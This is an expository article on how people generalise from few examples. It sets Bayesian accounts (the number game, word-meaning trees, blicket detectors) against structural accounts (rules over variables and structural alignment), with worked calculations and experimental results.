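# Learning from Few Examples: Bayesian Inference, Structured Symbols and the Limits of Bayesian Networks

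## The problem of learning from few examples

Learning from few examples is the ability to reach a correct general conclusion after seeing only one case or a handful. Children do it when they learn words, and adults do it when they pick up the rules of an unfamiliar game. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists study this ability because logic alone cannot explain it. A small set of examples always fits many conclusions, yet people tend to settle on the same one. Two explanations have dominated the debate. One is that learners weigh possible conclusions by their probability, and the other is that they build explicit structures out of symbols, much as a grammar builds sentences out of words.

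Suppose a child sees a Dalmatian and hears a parent say "dog" once. The word could mean dogs, Dalmatians, mammals, pets, things with fur, things that run, or all dogs except Chihuahuas. Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues give a similar list in *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development* and note that it could go on indefinitely. Yet young children learn what "dog" means, even though nothing in the scene rules out the other meanings and adults do not systematically tell children what a word does not mean.

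Some of the rival meanings would fit any number of further examples. In a passage of *Word and Object* (1960) reproduced in *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit is in view. The speaker would use the word on exactly the same occasions whether it meant a rabbit, a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or an undetached part of a rabbit. Seeing more rabbits therefore cannot rule out "rabbit part" in the way that seeing a poodle called "dog" rules out "Dalmatian". The linguist can settle on "rabbit", the obvious translation, only by assuming that the speaker, like most people, has a short word for whole rabbits and none for their stages.

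An assumption of this sort is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs one, because more than one generalisation always fits the data. A bias can also mislead. Perfors and colleagues discuss the proposal that children expect a noun to name a middle-sized category, such as dogs, rather than Dalmatians or animals. That expectation helps children learn "dog" but makes it harder to learn "Dalmatian", "animal" and every other noun for a narrower or broader category. The dispute is therefore over which biases children have, what form they take, and whether they are innate or learned.

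People can easily overstate how much a child learns from a single example. In the classic experiment, reported in *Acquiring a Single New Word* (Carey and Bartlett, 1978), nursery teachers casually asked three-year-olds to fetch the "chromium" tray, "not the red one". The tray was olive green. Seven to ten days later, an experimenter laid out nine colours and asked for the chromium one. Of the 19 children, 47 per cent chose olive or a colour they consistently confused with it. So did 35 per cent of 20 other children who had never heard the word, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After two more encounters with the word, ten weeks on, the first group's figure rose to 63 per cent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Carey and Bartlett called the first, quick learning of a word's meaning "fast mapping", and said explicitly that it covers only a small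 fraction of what the child will eventually know. The children also had help, because the contrast with "red" showed them that "chromium" was a colour.

### Bayes' rule

Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the probabilistic approach in the eighteenth century. It treats a degree of belief as a number between 0 and 1, and it starts from a hypothesis space, the set of possible explanations that a learner can consider. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before the data come in. Each also has a likelihood, the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. To revise beliefs, the learner multiplies prior by likelihood for every hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In symbols, for a hypothesis *h* and data *d*:

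P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

The bar means "given", and the denominator sums over every hypothesis h′ in the space. The result, P(h | d), is the posterior probability. Revising belief in this way is called Bayesian inference.

*Probabilistic graphical models*, a set of course slides by Lake and Gureckis, gives the example of John, who is coughing and may have a cold, emphysema or stomach flu. The slides give no figures, so the ones used here are invented. The prior probabilities are 50 per cent for a cold, 1 per cent for emphysema and 49 per cent for stomach flu, and the three illnesses cause a cough 80, 90 and 10 per cent of the time. Multiplying each prior by the matching cough rate gives 0.40, 0.009 and 0.049, and dividing by their sum gives about 87 per cent for the cold, 2 per cent for emphysema and 11 per cent for stomach flu. A cold is the most probable diagnosis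 because it is common and usually causes a cough, whereas emphysema causes a cough slightly more often but is rare, and stomach flu is almost as common as a cold but seldom causes a cough.

The probabilities of the hypotheses always sum to 1, so raising one lowers the combined probability of the others. It also means that a hypothesis outside the space can never gain probability. If John has whooping cough, the calculation will still divide all the probability among the three wrong hypotheses in the space.

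The child with the Dalmatian still needs an inductive bias under Bayes' rule, which expresses it through the prior and the choice of hypothesis space. A child who had never considered "all dogs except Chihuahuas", or who gave it a tiny prior, would not be misled by it. The likelihood can also help. If the speaker draws examples from inside the concept, each example raises the probability of narrower concepts that fit relative to broader ones (the size principle).

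The rule also works with any hypothesis that assigns probabilities to data. Perfors and colleagues list grammars, taxonomies, logical rules and causal graphs among the possibilities. The set of hypotheses can even be infinite. In one of their examples, a learner guesses which rectangle on a plane a few dots came from, and every possible rectangle is a candidate.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows connect variables and never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables whose arrows point at it, and each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. In a well-built network, an arrow usually stands for a direct causal influence.

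The standard example, which the University of Washington's *Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Networks* works through, is a burglar alarm. Burglars set it off, and so, now and then, do minor earthquakes. Two neighbours, John and Mary, may phone when they hear it. That makes five yes-or-no variables and 2⁵ = 32 combinations of their values. A full table therefore needs 31 separate numbers, with the last one following from the rest because they sum to 1. The network needs 10. Lake and Gureckis fill in the tables like this:

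| Variable | Parents | Numbers needed | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 1 | 0.001 |
| Earthquake | none | 1 | 0.002 |
| Alarm | burglary, earthquake | 4 | 0.95 with both; 0.94 with burglary only; 0.29 with earthquake only; 0.001 with neither |
| John calls | alarm | 2 | 0.90 with alarm; 0.05 without |
| Mary calls | alarm | 2 | 0.70 with alarm; 0.01 without |

The network needs fewer numbers because some arrows are missing. Once we know whether the alarm rang, John's call depends on nothing else in the graph, so his table can leave out burglaries, earthquakes and Mary's call. The probability of any combination of values for all the variables is then the product of five numbers, one for each variable. The alarm's number comes from the row that matches whether there was a burglary and whether there was an earthquake, and each neighbour's comes from the row that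 matches whether the alarm rang. If a variable's value is "no", its number is 1 minus the figure in the table.

The probability of a false alarm with no burglar, no earthquake and both neighbours calling is 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.00063. The same tables can be used to reason from effects to causes. If both neighbours call, the probability of a burglary is about 28 per cent by Bayes' rule. This is far above the initial 0.1 per cent, but burglaries are so rare that earthquakes, false alarms and mistaken calls are together still more likely.

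Bayesian inference does not require a Bayesian network. John's cough needed only three hypotheses and some multiplication. Lake and Gureckis point out that many Bayesian models of thinking can be redrawn as a network with just two nodes, "hypothesis" and "data", but the table between them may be enormously complicated. The drawing then tells us very little. Using a network does not require Bayesian learning either, since an engineer could fill in the alarm's tables by counting past burglaries, with no prior over hypotheses. An objection to one is therefore not automatically an objection to the other. For example, unmanageable tables would be a problem for the network notation, while children ignoring priors would be a problem for Bayesian inference as a theory of how children think, whatever the notation.

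### Symbols, variables and grounding

In the structural explanation, a symbol is a discrete internal token that stands for something and can combine with others by rules. The numeral 7, for example, looks nothing like seven objects, but the rules of arithmetic still combine it with other numerals. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) adds the stricter condition that the rules themselves must be present in the system as symbols. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but no part of it contains that rule. The difference matters for research on infants, because a baby whose behaviour fits a rule may or may not have the rule in its head.

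Variable binding means temporarily assigning a particular item to a role in a rule. A learner who knows the pattern ABB and hears "wo fe fe" binds "wo" to A and "fe" to B, and can later put new syllables in the same places.

Compositionality means building new meanings or rules from known parts, so that the parts and their arrangement determine the whole. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" contain the same words and differ only in who fills which role. Fodor and Pylyshyn used this pair in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) to argue that thoughts, like sentences, must have reusable parts. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could know one sentence without the other, but no native speaker knows only one, and anyone who can think one of the thoughts can think the other. A single indivisible feature for "John as the one who loves" would not explain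 this, since it would share no part with a feature for "John as the one loved".

They were criticising connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with networks of simple units and adjustable connections. Perfors and colleagues reply that the criticism does not apply to the Bayesian approach, because a Bayesian hypothesis can itself be a grammar or a logical rule. That seems right about Bayesian inference in general, but whether the criticism applies to a particular model depends on the hypotheses its modeller included.

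Symbol grounding connects symbols to what they stand for through perception and action, not only through other symbols. Harnad gives the example of a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary, who would go endlessly from one meaningless character to the next. A child has grounded the word "dog" when she can pick out the dogs in a park.

### What a mind computes, and how

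Much of the argument between the two camps depends on a distinction that David Marr, a pioneer in the study of vision, drew between three questions in his book *Vision* (1982). His example was a supermarket cash register. The first question is what the register does and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and returning an item cancels its price. Mathematically, only addition meets all these conditions. The second question is how the register adds, meaning how it represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as starting with the right-hand digits and carrying. The third is what hardware carries out those steps. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register's circuits.

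Marr called these the levels of computational theory, of representation and algorithm, and of hardware implementation, and he thought scientists neglected the first. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, without aerodynamics.

Bayesian modellers often appeal to Marr and present their theories as accounts of what human inference achieves, leaving aside the psychological processes behind it (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015). Perfors and colleagues describe their own work this way. On this reading, children can generalise as Bayes' rule prescribes without multiplying probabilities, so it is no objection that toddlers cannot do the sums. But a set of symbolic rules, a neural network or a crude shortcut might all produce the same guesses, and a model that predicts only the guesses does not show which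 of them people use. Marr suggested that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits, so people's mistakes can be more informative than their successes.

Claims about symbols and variables, by contrast, mostly concern representation. A child could therefore solve the problem that Bayes' rule describes using the structures that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe, and some of the disagreement disappears once each claim is placed at its proper level.

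The rest of the debate depends partly on experiments, whose results are often reported as effect sizes or Bayes factors. An effect size, written *d* or *g*, is the difference between two conditions' averages in units of standard deviation, so *d* = 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, so a factor of 10 means the data were ten times as probable under the first.

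Researchers still dispute whether children who generalise from a few examples draw the conclusions that Bayes' rule prescribes, or only appear to in certain tasks. They also dispute whether infants who notice a pattern like ABB learn an abstract rule with variables or something shallower, such as a feel for repetition. It is also unclear whether the models still work with thousands of classes and causes, and whether they can compose what they have learned into rules that nobody supplied in advance. Another open question is where the symbols come from, since newborns don't start with dogs, syllables and alarms already labelled, as most models of either kind do.

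## The Bayesian account: weighing hypotheses by probability

From the late 1990s, cognitive scientists including Joshua Tenenbaum, Thomas Griffiths, Fei Xu and Alison Gopnik argued that people generalise well from few examples because they in effect follow Bayes' rule. They usually define a hypothesis space for a small task, calculate the posterior probabilities, and compare them with the judgements of adults or children.

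### The number game

The calculation is easiest to follow in a guessing game with whole numbers. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked people to imagine a short computer program that accepts only the numbers from 1 to 100 that fit a simple concept, such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45". The player sees one or more numbers picked at random from those the program accepts, and judges which others it would accept.

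Suppose the first example is 16 and the player has only two hypotheses in mind. The program may accept the even numbers up to 100, of which there are 50, or the powers of two from 2 to 64, of which there are six. Suppose also that the player starts out thinking "even numbers" nine times as probable, so that the priors are 0.9 and 0.1. (Tenenbaum's own model gives the two concepts equal priors. The odds of 9 to 1 are invented, to put the powers of two well behind at the start.)

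If the concept is "even numbers", a random draw produces 16 one time in 50. If it is "powers of two", the chance is one in six. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.9 × 1/50 = 0.018 for the even numbers and 0.1 × 1/6 = 0.0167 for the powers of two. The probability of the powers of two is therefore 0.0167 / (0.018 + 0.0167) = 0.48, so a single example has almost offset the nine-to-one disadvantage. If the next examples are 8, 2 and 64, each one multiplies the odds in favour of the powers of two by 50/6, or about 8.3.

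| Examples so far | Odds of "powers of two" against "even numbers" | Probability of "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.93 to 1 | 0.48 |
| 16, 8 | 7.7 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 536 to 1 | 0.998 |

All four examples are even, so they are still consistent with "even numbers". But that hypothesis becomes improbable, because four random draws from the even numbers would all be among those six powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries.

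The same reasoning works for any concept. If a hypothesis *h* covers size(*h*) items, and each is equally likely to turn up as an example, then each has a probability of 1/size(*h*) on every draw. For a set *X* of *n* independent examples, the probabilities multiply:

P(X | h) = (1/size(h))ⁿ if h covers every example, and 0 if it does not

According to the size principle, when two hypotheses both fit the examples, the narrower one always has the higher likelihood, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

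The size principle alone would stop people generalising at all. The set that contains only 16, 8, 2 and 64 has four members, and its likelihood is about five times that of the set of all six powers of two. "Powers of two except 32" also has a higher likelihood than the full set. The full set is more probable than these hypotheses only if their priors are low enough, and people do seem to find them bizarre. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* that a learner who gave every possible set the same prior would always conclude that the concept covers only the examples.

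To judge whether a new number belongs to the concept, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it. After 16 alone, in the two-hypothesis game, 32 is certain to belong because both hypotheses include it, while 10 has a probability of 0.52. After all four examples, the probability for 10 drops to 0.002. Tenenbaum used this step to explain why people sometimes seem to judge by vague resemblance and sometimes by a sharp rule. When many hypotheses are still plausible, the sum falls gradually from likely to unlikely numbers. When one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, the sum is close to 0 or 1 for every number.

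Eight people played the game, rating 30 test numbers in each round. After 16 alone they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, nearly all the ratings were close to 1 for powers of two and close to 0 for other numbers. The examples 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit no simple rule, and people accepted numbers near them but became doubtful once a number was two or three above the highest or below the lowest.

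Tenenbaum's full model had 5,083 hypotheses. All but 33 were intervals such as "16 to 23". The other 33 were mathematical properties such as "prime" or "multiple of ten", and together they received half the prior probability. The model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74 per cent for a version without the size principle and 47 per cent for a version that always picked the smallest fitting hypothesis. This is good evidence that one calculation can yield both kinds of behaviour. However, the sample was very small, and Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses by hand and treated two of the prior's settings as adjustable. He also thought the brain might use separate circuits for judging resemblance and applying rules, with Bayes' rule describing what they achieve together.

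### How the examples came about

The size principle depends on strong sampling, the assumption that the examples were drawn only from within the concept. Under weak sampling, the examples are chosen without regard to the concept, and the learner then finds out whether each one belongs to it.

Suppose the player proposes 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the program accepts each one. A program for even numbers would certainly accept all four, and so would a program for powers of two. The likelihoods are both 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 and "powers of two" still has a probability of 0.10. The player would learn far more by proposing 10, since a "no" would rule out the even numbers. The same four numbers are strong evidence when a teacher picks them as examples, but no evidence either way when the player proposes them.

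Tenenbaum tested the assumption in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*. Six people saw dots on a screen, which supposedly showed the insulin and cholesterol levels of healthy patients, and tried to draw the rectangle that marked the healthy range. The instructions described the dots as a random sample from inside that range. Over 216 trials, Tenenbaum varied the number of dots from 2 to 50 and how far apart they were.

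People drew their rectangles well outside the dots when the dots were few or widely spread, and close to them when the dots were many or tightly bunched. The size principle predicts both effects, because dots that keep falling in one small part of a large rectangle are unlikely to have been drawn from the whole of it. Under weak sampling, neither the number nor the spread should matter. Always choosing the smallest rectangle around the dots would leave no margin.

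The experimenter told these participants how the dots were generated. Children get no such explanation when adults name objects, so applying the size principle to word learning requires assuming that children treat the named objects as a fair sample of what the word covers.

### A tree of word meanings

Xu and Tenenbaum made that assumption in their model of how people learn names for kinds of objects. They started from an inference that older theories had trouble explaining. After hearing "fep" applied to a Dalmatian, and then to three more Dalmatians, most people would suspect that "fep" means Dalmatian rather than dog. One older theory held that children learn words by eliminating wrong meanings, but the three extra Dalmatians eliminate nothing, since they are all dogs too. Another held that children learn by associating words with features, but every fep so far has had the features of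 both a Dalmatian and a dog, so the two associations are equally strong.

To build a hypothesis space, Xu and Tenenbaum asked 22 students to rate the similarity of pairs of objects in photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. A clustering program then joined the most similar objects into small groups, and joined those into larger groups until it had a single tree. The clusters included Dalmatians, dogs and animals, each inside the next. Every cluster counted as a possible word meaning, except two that reflected only tiny visual differences. Sets outside the tree, such as "all dogs except Labradors", had a prior of zero.

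The likelihoods were also calculated from the tree. Each cluster has a height between 0 and 1, which is the average dissimilarity of its members. Height stands in for the cluster's size, because the members of a category such as dogs cannot all be counted. The likelihood of n examples is (1/(height + 0.05))ⁿ, where the 0.05 prevents division by zero. If height + 0.05 were four times as large for the dog cluster as for the Dalmatian cluster, one Dalmatian would favour the narrower meaning by a factor of 4, and three Dalmatians by a factor of 64.

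The prior of a cluster is the difference between its height and that of the next cluster up. It is large when the members resemble one another much more than they resemble anything outside the cluster. The cluster of all dogs has a prior of 0.131, while a slightly smaller cluster, roughly the dogs with a lot of white on them, has only 0.023. The size principle alone would favor the smaller cluster whenever the examples happened to be dogs with a lot of white, and the prior corrects this.

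The model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the choices of adults who had seen one or three feps and then picked out others. When Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the priors of "dog", "truck" and "pepper" by ten, to represent a preference for middle-sized categories, the correlation rose to 0.99. The same change did not improve the fit for three- and four-year-olds, where the correlation went from 0.91 to 0.89. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults may acquire this preference through long experience with words. If so, it cannot be what gets children started on word learning, contrary to what some psychologists had proposed.

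The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks. The adults whose choices the model predicted had also supplied the similarity ratings for its tree. They gave these ratings straight after the naming task, and the experimenters had told them to rate by whatever had mattered to them in choosing. The model therefore started from a description of these people's own categories. Its contribution was to predict how their guesses changed between one example and three, which similarity alone did not predict. Models that averaged the resemblance to each example did not narrow their predictions after three Dalmatians.

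### Learning the biases themselves

In all these models the researcher decided in advance what the learner would find plausible. Kemp (2008) argued in *The acquisition of inductive constraints* that learners can acquire much of this prior knowledge by Bayesian inference as well. He used hierarchical Bayesian models, which have hypotheses at more than one level. Hypotheses about what names are like in general, at the upper level, determine the priors for lower-level hypotheses about particular words, such as what "cup" means. Seeing a few cups therefore teaches the learner something about both cups and names in general.

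The shape bias is one piece of general knowledge about names. Landau and colleagues found that two-year-olds prefer to extend a new object name to things of the same shape rather than the same texture, size or colour. An example with invented figures shows how a child might learn this bias. Suppose she considers two equally probable hypotheses, that things with the same name share a shape or that they share a colour. Under either hypothesis, things with the same name match on the property that counts nine times in ten, and on the other property by luck one time in five.

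She now sees two cups with the same shape and different colours. If shape is what counts, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If colour is what counts, it is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The shape hypothesis is now 36 times as probable as the colour hypothesis, which gives it a probability of 0.97. If she then sees two spoons that also match only in shape, the probability rises above 0.999.

Then she hears "dax" for a single unfamiliar object. One dax cannot show whether shape or colour matters, but she has already learned from cups and spoons that shape does, so she expects another dax to have the same shape with a probability of about 0.9. On this account, children's ability to learn a word from one example would depend on the many examples of other words they had already heard. Every noun a child learns is evidence about nouns in general, which is why Kemp concludes that learners can quickly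 acquire biases such as this expectation about shape.

Kemp's own model of the shape bias tracks how much features vary within categories. Another of his models chooses among ways of organising a set of things, such as a tree, a chain or a ring, so it can learn a kind of structure that Xu and Tenenbaum had assumed. The hierarchical approach makes the built-in assumptions more general but doesn't remove them, because someone must still supply the top level. In the example above, the child already knew that objects have shapes and colours and that these were worth comparing. Kemp accepts this limitation and cites a theorem showing that no learning method beats random guessing when averaged over every conceivable situation.

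### Causes and blickets

So far the hypotheses have been sets of numbers or objects, and a Bayesian network would have added little. In causal learning, the hypotheses themselves are Bayesian networks. Gopnik came to these networks through the "theory theory", the view that children build everyday theories of the world and revise them in response to evidence, as scientists do. Gopnik and Wellman (2014) date that view to about twenty years earlier. Gopnik (2004) thought it lacked a precise account of how the learning works, and causal Bayesian networks offered one. In *A theory of causal learning in children*, Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues (2004) proposed that children learn "causal maps" of the world in the form of these networks.

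Because the arrows in such a network stand for causes, the graph also shows what would happen if someone intervened. For example, if the owner sets off the burglar alarm with a test button, John and Mary will still phone, but a burglary becomes no more probable, because the arrow runs from burglary to alarm. A record of which events tend to occur together would not be enough to distinguish hearing the alarm from setting it off.

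To study how children learn such networks, psychologists use the blicket detector, a machine that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The child has to work out which objects are blickets. In the most informative version, blocks A and B set the machine off together, and then A sets it off alone. The experimenter asks the child whether B is a blicket.

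In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues treat the problem as a choice among four networks. Each has three variables: whether A is on the machine, whether B is on it, and whether it lights up. An arrow runs from a block to the machine only if that block is a blicket, so the networks have no arrows, an arrow from A only, an arrow from B only, or arrows from both. The machine's table is filled in by a rule they call the activation law, under which the machine lights up if at least one blicket is on it and otherwise stays dark.

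The priors depend on how common blickets are. If each block has probability ρ of being a blicket, independently of the others, the priors of the four networks are (1 − ρ)² for no arrows, ρ(1 − ρ) for A only, ρ(1 − ρ) for B only, and ρ² for both. The table shows the calculation for ρ = 1/6 and ρ = 5/6.

| | Rare: at the start | Rare: after A and B together | Rare: after A alone | Common: at the start | Common: after A and B together | Common: after A alone |
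|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is a blicket | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Only B | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Both | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| **Probability that B is a blicket** | **0.17** | **0.55** | **0.17** | **0.83** | **0.86** | **0.83** |

When A and B set off the machine together, at least one must be a blicket, which raises the probability that B is one. When A then sets it off alone, A fully explains the first activation, so B's probability returns to its starting value, the proportion of blickets in the world. A child who reasons this way should conclude that B is a blicket if blickets are common and that it is not if they are rare, even though the demonstrations with A and B are the same in both cases.

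Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik tried this with three- and four-year-olds in 2004, as Sobel (2011) reports in *Domain-Specific Causal Knowledge and Children's Reasoning about Possibility*. The children first watched 12 identical wooden blocks go on the machine. Two of the blocks set it off for one group, and ten did for the other. After the demonstrations with two new blocks, A and B, every child called A a blicket. Four-year-olds called B a blicket about 80 per cent of the time when blickets were common and about 20 per cent of the time when they were rare. Three-year-olds called it a blicket about 80 per cent of the time in both groups.

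The four-year-olds' figures are very close to 0.83 and 0.17, but this may be partly luck, because a child who gave B a probability of 0.17 and always chose the more probable answer would never say yes. The evidence is the difference between the groups, which simple theories of association do not predict. B had been on the machine only when it lit up, so a child who learned only which blocks go with the machine lighting up should have called B a blicket in both groups. According to Benton, Kamper and colleagues, in *Don't throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater*, even a modified theory of association, which can lower the rating of an absent block, does not predict that children's answers depend on how common blickets are.

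Sobel attributes the three-year-olds' answers to what they know. The calculation in the table assumes the activation law, and a child who doubts that blickets work reliably should draw other conclusions. If a blicket set off the machine only three times in ten, two successes among 12 blocks would suggest that more than half of them were blickets, and if A and B had set it off together twice, the probability that B is a blicket would end at about 0.78. Sobel thinks three-year-olds have yet to grasp that something stable about a block makes the machine go, not that they believe the machine is unreliable.

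Sobel and Munro tested this idea with Mr. Blicket, a blicket machine with cardboard eyes that lit up as though it were chatting with the experimenter. They told three-year-olds that Mr. Blicket lit up when he liked an object, because children of that age understand that people's likes have stable reasons. Now 93 per cent said that he liked B when he liked most things, and 44 per cent said so when he liked few. When the experimenters instead said that he lit up because he was "thinking about" an object, which three-year-olds understand less well, 72 per cent accepted B even though such objects were rare. The figure was also 72 per cent for a machine without eyes or likes that lit up by itself. The results support Sobel's claim that three-year-olds can use the base rate once they understand the cause, although 44 per cent is still well above the one-in-six rate they had seen.

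Griffiths and colleagues ran a more exact test with 60 college students. They told the students that a disguised coffee maker could detect "super lead" in golf pencils. Each of five groups saw a different proportion of super pencils, from one in six to five in six. The students rated two new pencils before the demonstrations, after both were placed on the machine together, and after pencil A was placed on it alone. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.97 with the 30 average ratings. Its only parameter was the proportion of super pencils each group had seen, so nothing was fitted to the ratings. A leading measure of causal strength, which ignores how common causes are, correlated at only 0.33.

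The evidence from children is less settled. In 2009 McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues used a stricter comparison, asking children about B both after A had worked alone and after an unrelated block had worked alone. Five- and six-year-olds rated B lower when A had worked, as the Bayesian calculation predicts, but four-year-olds did not. This makes it less certain that the four-year-olds in Sobel's experiments were revising their opinion of B when they saw A work.

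Benton and colleagues, including Sobel, then tested five- and six-year-olds with more blocks. In one experiment, three blocks set off the machine together, and the children then saw what one of them did alone. They revised their opinions of the other two. They failed to revise their opinions in a more demanding experiment, where they saw what two of the blocks did. In both experiments, a simple associative model fitted the children's answers better than a simple Bayesian one. Benton and colleagues suggest that children can reason in either way but fall back on association when the task gets harder. A Bayesian learner has four networks to compare with two blocks and 16 with four, while an associative learner tracks only one number per block.

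## The structural account: variables, relations and comparison

The Bayesian models of number concepts, word meanings and blickets all start with hypotheses that a researcher has written down, and use probability to weigh them. Some psychologists and computer scientists think the form of the hypotheses explains more than the weighing does. In their view, a learner generalises quickly because she describes an example by its parts and the relations between them, and such a description already fits new cases. Their theories use probability little or not at all. They disagree about how much structure the learner starts with. Some give her rules with variables, others give her only the ability to compare, and one computer model starts from bare lists of features.

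### Rules over variables

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2003) argued in *The Algebraic Mind* that people operate on variables, as algebra does. The equation y = x + 2 gives an answer for every number, including numbers nobody has tried. The rule ABB is equally general, because it specifies only the places A and B. Marcus built his case on rules that hold for every member of a class, which he called universally quantified mappings. English speakers seem to use one when they meet a new verb such as "fax" and immediately form "faxed", because the rule adds "-ed" to any stem.

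Marcus used copying, the simplest of these mappings, to show how such rules differ from what an ordinary neural network learns. Suppose a network has four input units and four output units, each on or off, and must reproduce whatever number it receives. It trains on even binary numbers such as 0110 and 1010, which always end in 0. Training changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input unit is always off, so its connections never change, and the last output unit learns only to stay off. Given 1111, the network will tend to answer 1110. People given the same examples usually answer 1111, because they take the task to be "copy x".

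Some networks can handle variables. If a single unit represents a number by its level of activity, one connection of strength 1 copies every number correctly. Marcus therefore thought the relationship between networks and rules was subtler than most people in the debate had allowed. For him, the important questions were whether the mind performs operations over variables and, if so, how neurons carry them out. His best-known evidence came from a 1999 experiment in which seven-month-olds distinguished ABA from ABB sentences made of new syllables. Other laboratories have since tried to repeat it.

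Fodor and Pylyshyn reached a similar conclusion from the systematicity of thought, their term for the link between thoughts such as "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Systematicity would help to explain how a single example can teach so much. A listener who knows 20 people by name and hears a new verb once, in "John daxes Mary", can tell who did what to whom in 380 sentences (20 × 19). Fodor and Pylyshyn found the same regularity in reasoning. People who infer that John went to the shop from "John and Mary went to the shop" will also infer it when the sentence names three or four people. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that a thought of the form "P and Q" has P as a part, and that mental processes can pick out that part whatever it means.

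According to *Systematicity redux*, the argument leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If their networks cannot explain systematicity, connectionists have no adequate theory of the mind. If the networks explain it by implementing a "language of thought", in which mental symbols combine as words do, connectionists have described how that language is implemented but have not offered an alternative to it.

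However, systematicity describes people who already know a language, and it does not explain how an infant learns a rule from a few examples.

### Structural alignment

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people understand a comparison by matching the relations in one case with those in the other, which she and her colleagues call structural alignment. The computer scientist Kenneth Forbus and others turned the theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, which finds the best match between two descriptions.

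Suppose a learner hears "la ta ta" and then "gai mu mu". She first describes each sentence by the order of its syllables, which syllables match, and how they sound.

| | "la ta ta" | "gai mu mu" | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | "la", then "ta", then "ta" | "gai", then "mu", then "mu" | three syllables in sequence |
| Second and third syllables | the same | the same | the same |
| First syllable and the others | different | different | different |
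| First consonant | l, voiced | g, voiced | voiced |
| Later consonants | t, voiceless | m, voiced | nothing |

She then looks for the best of the six ways to pair the three syllables with the other three. If she matched "la" with a "mu", the two "ta"s would have to correspond to "gai" and the other "mu", which differ, so the pairing would not preserve the sameness of the "ta"s. If she matched each "ta" with the wrong "mu", the pairing would not preserve their order. Pairing the syllables in order preserves all the relations.

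Next she keeps what the two sentences share and drops the rest, including most of the sounds. This leaves a sequence of three syllables in which the last two match and the first differs from them. It also leaves one incidental detail, that the first consonant is voiced, because l and g are both voiced (the vocal cords vibrate). A third sentence such as "ko ga ga", which starts with a voiceless k, would remove that detail.

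When she hears "wo fe fe", she aligns it with this stripped-down description, with "wo" in the first position and the two "fe"s in the others. The description leads her to expect the last two syllables to match, which they do here but not in "wo fe wo". Aligning "wo" with the first position works much like binding it to the variable A, but the learner has not formed an explicit rule containing A.

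*Modeling infant learning via symbolic structural alignment* (Kuehne, Gentner and Forbus, 2000) simulated the 1999 infant experiment in this way. The program received 16 sentences, all ABA or all ABB, with each syllable described by 12 features of its sound. One component marked which syllables in a sentence were alike. Another compared each sentence with the generalisation so far and kept only the overlap, so the details of particular sounds gradually dropped out. The program then scored how well four sentences with new syllables matched the final generalisation.

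| Pattern in training | Match with two new ABA sentences | Match with two new ABB sentences |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | 0.66 and 0.69 | 0.49 and 0.46 |
| ABB | 0.33 and 0.35 | 0.78 and 0.75 |

Sentences with the unfamiliar pattern also produced failed expectations, and Kuehne and colleagues suggest that infants look longer because they need time to deal with these failures. The program needed no feedback and received each sentence once, whereas the infants heard each three times. A rival neural network needed 50,000 trials of preliminary training on the syllables.

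The program learned quickly partly because Kuehne and colleagues assumed that infants notice the order of syllables and whether two syllables match, so it only had to learn that the same matches kept recurring. Its scores are also lower than they should be if it had fully learned the pattern. It admitted a new example to a category only at 0.85 or above, so if the test scores are on the same scale, as they appear to be, it would have rejected even the sentences with the right pattern.

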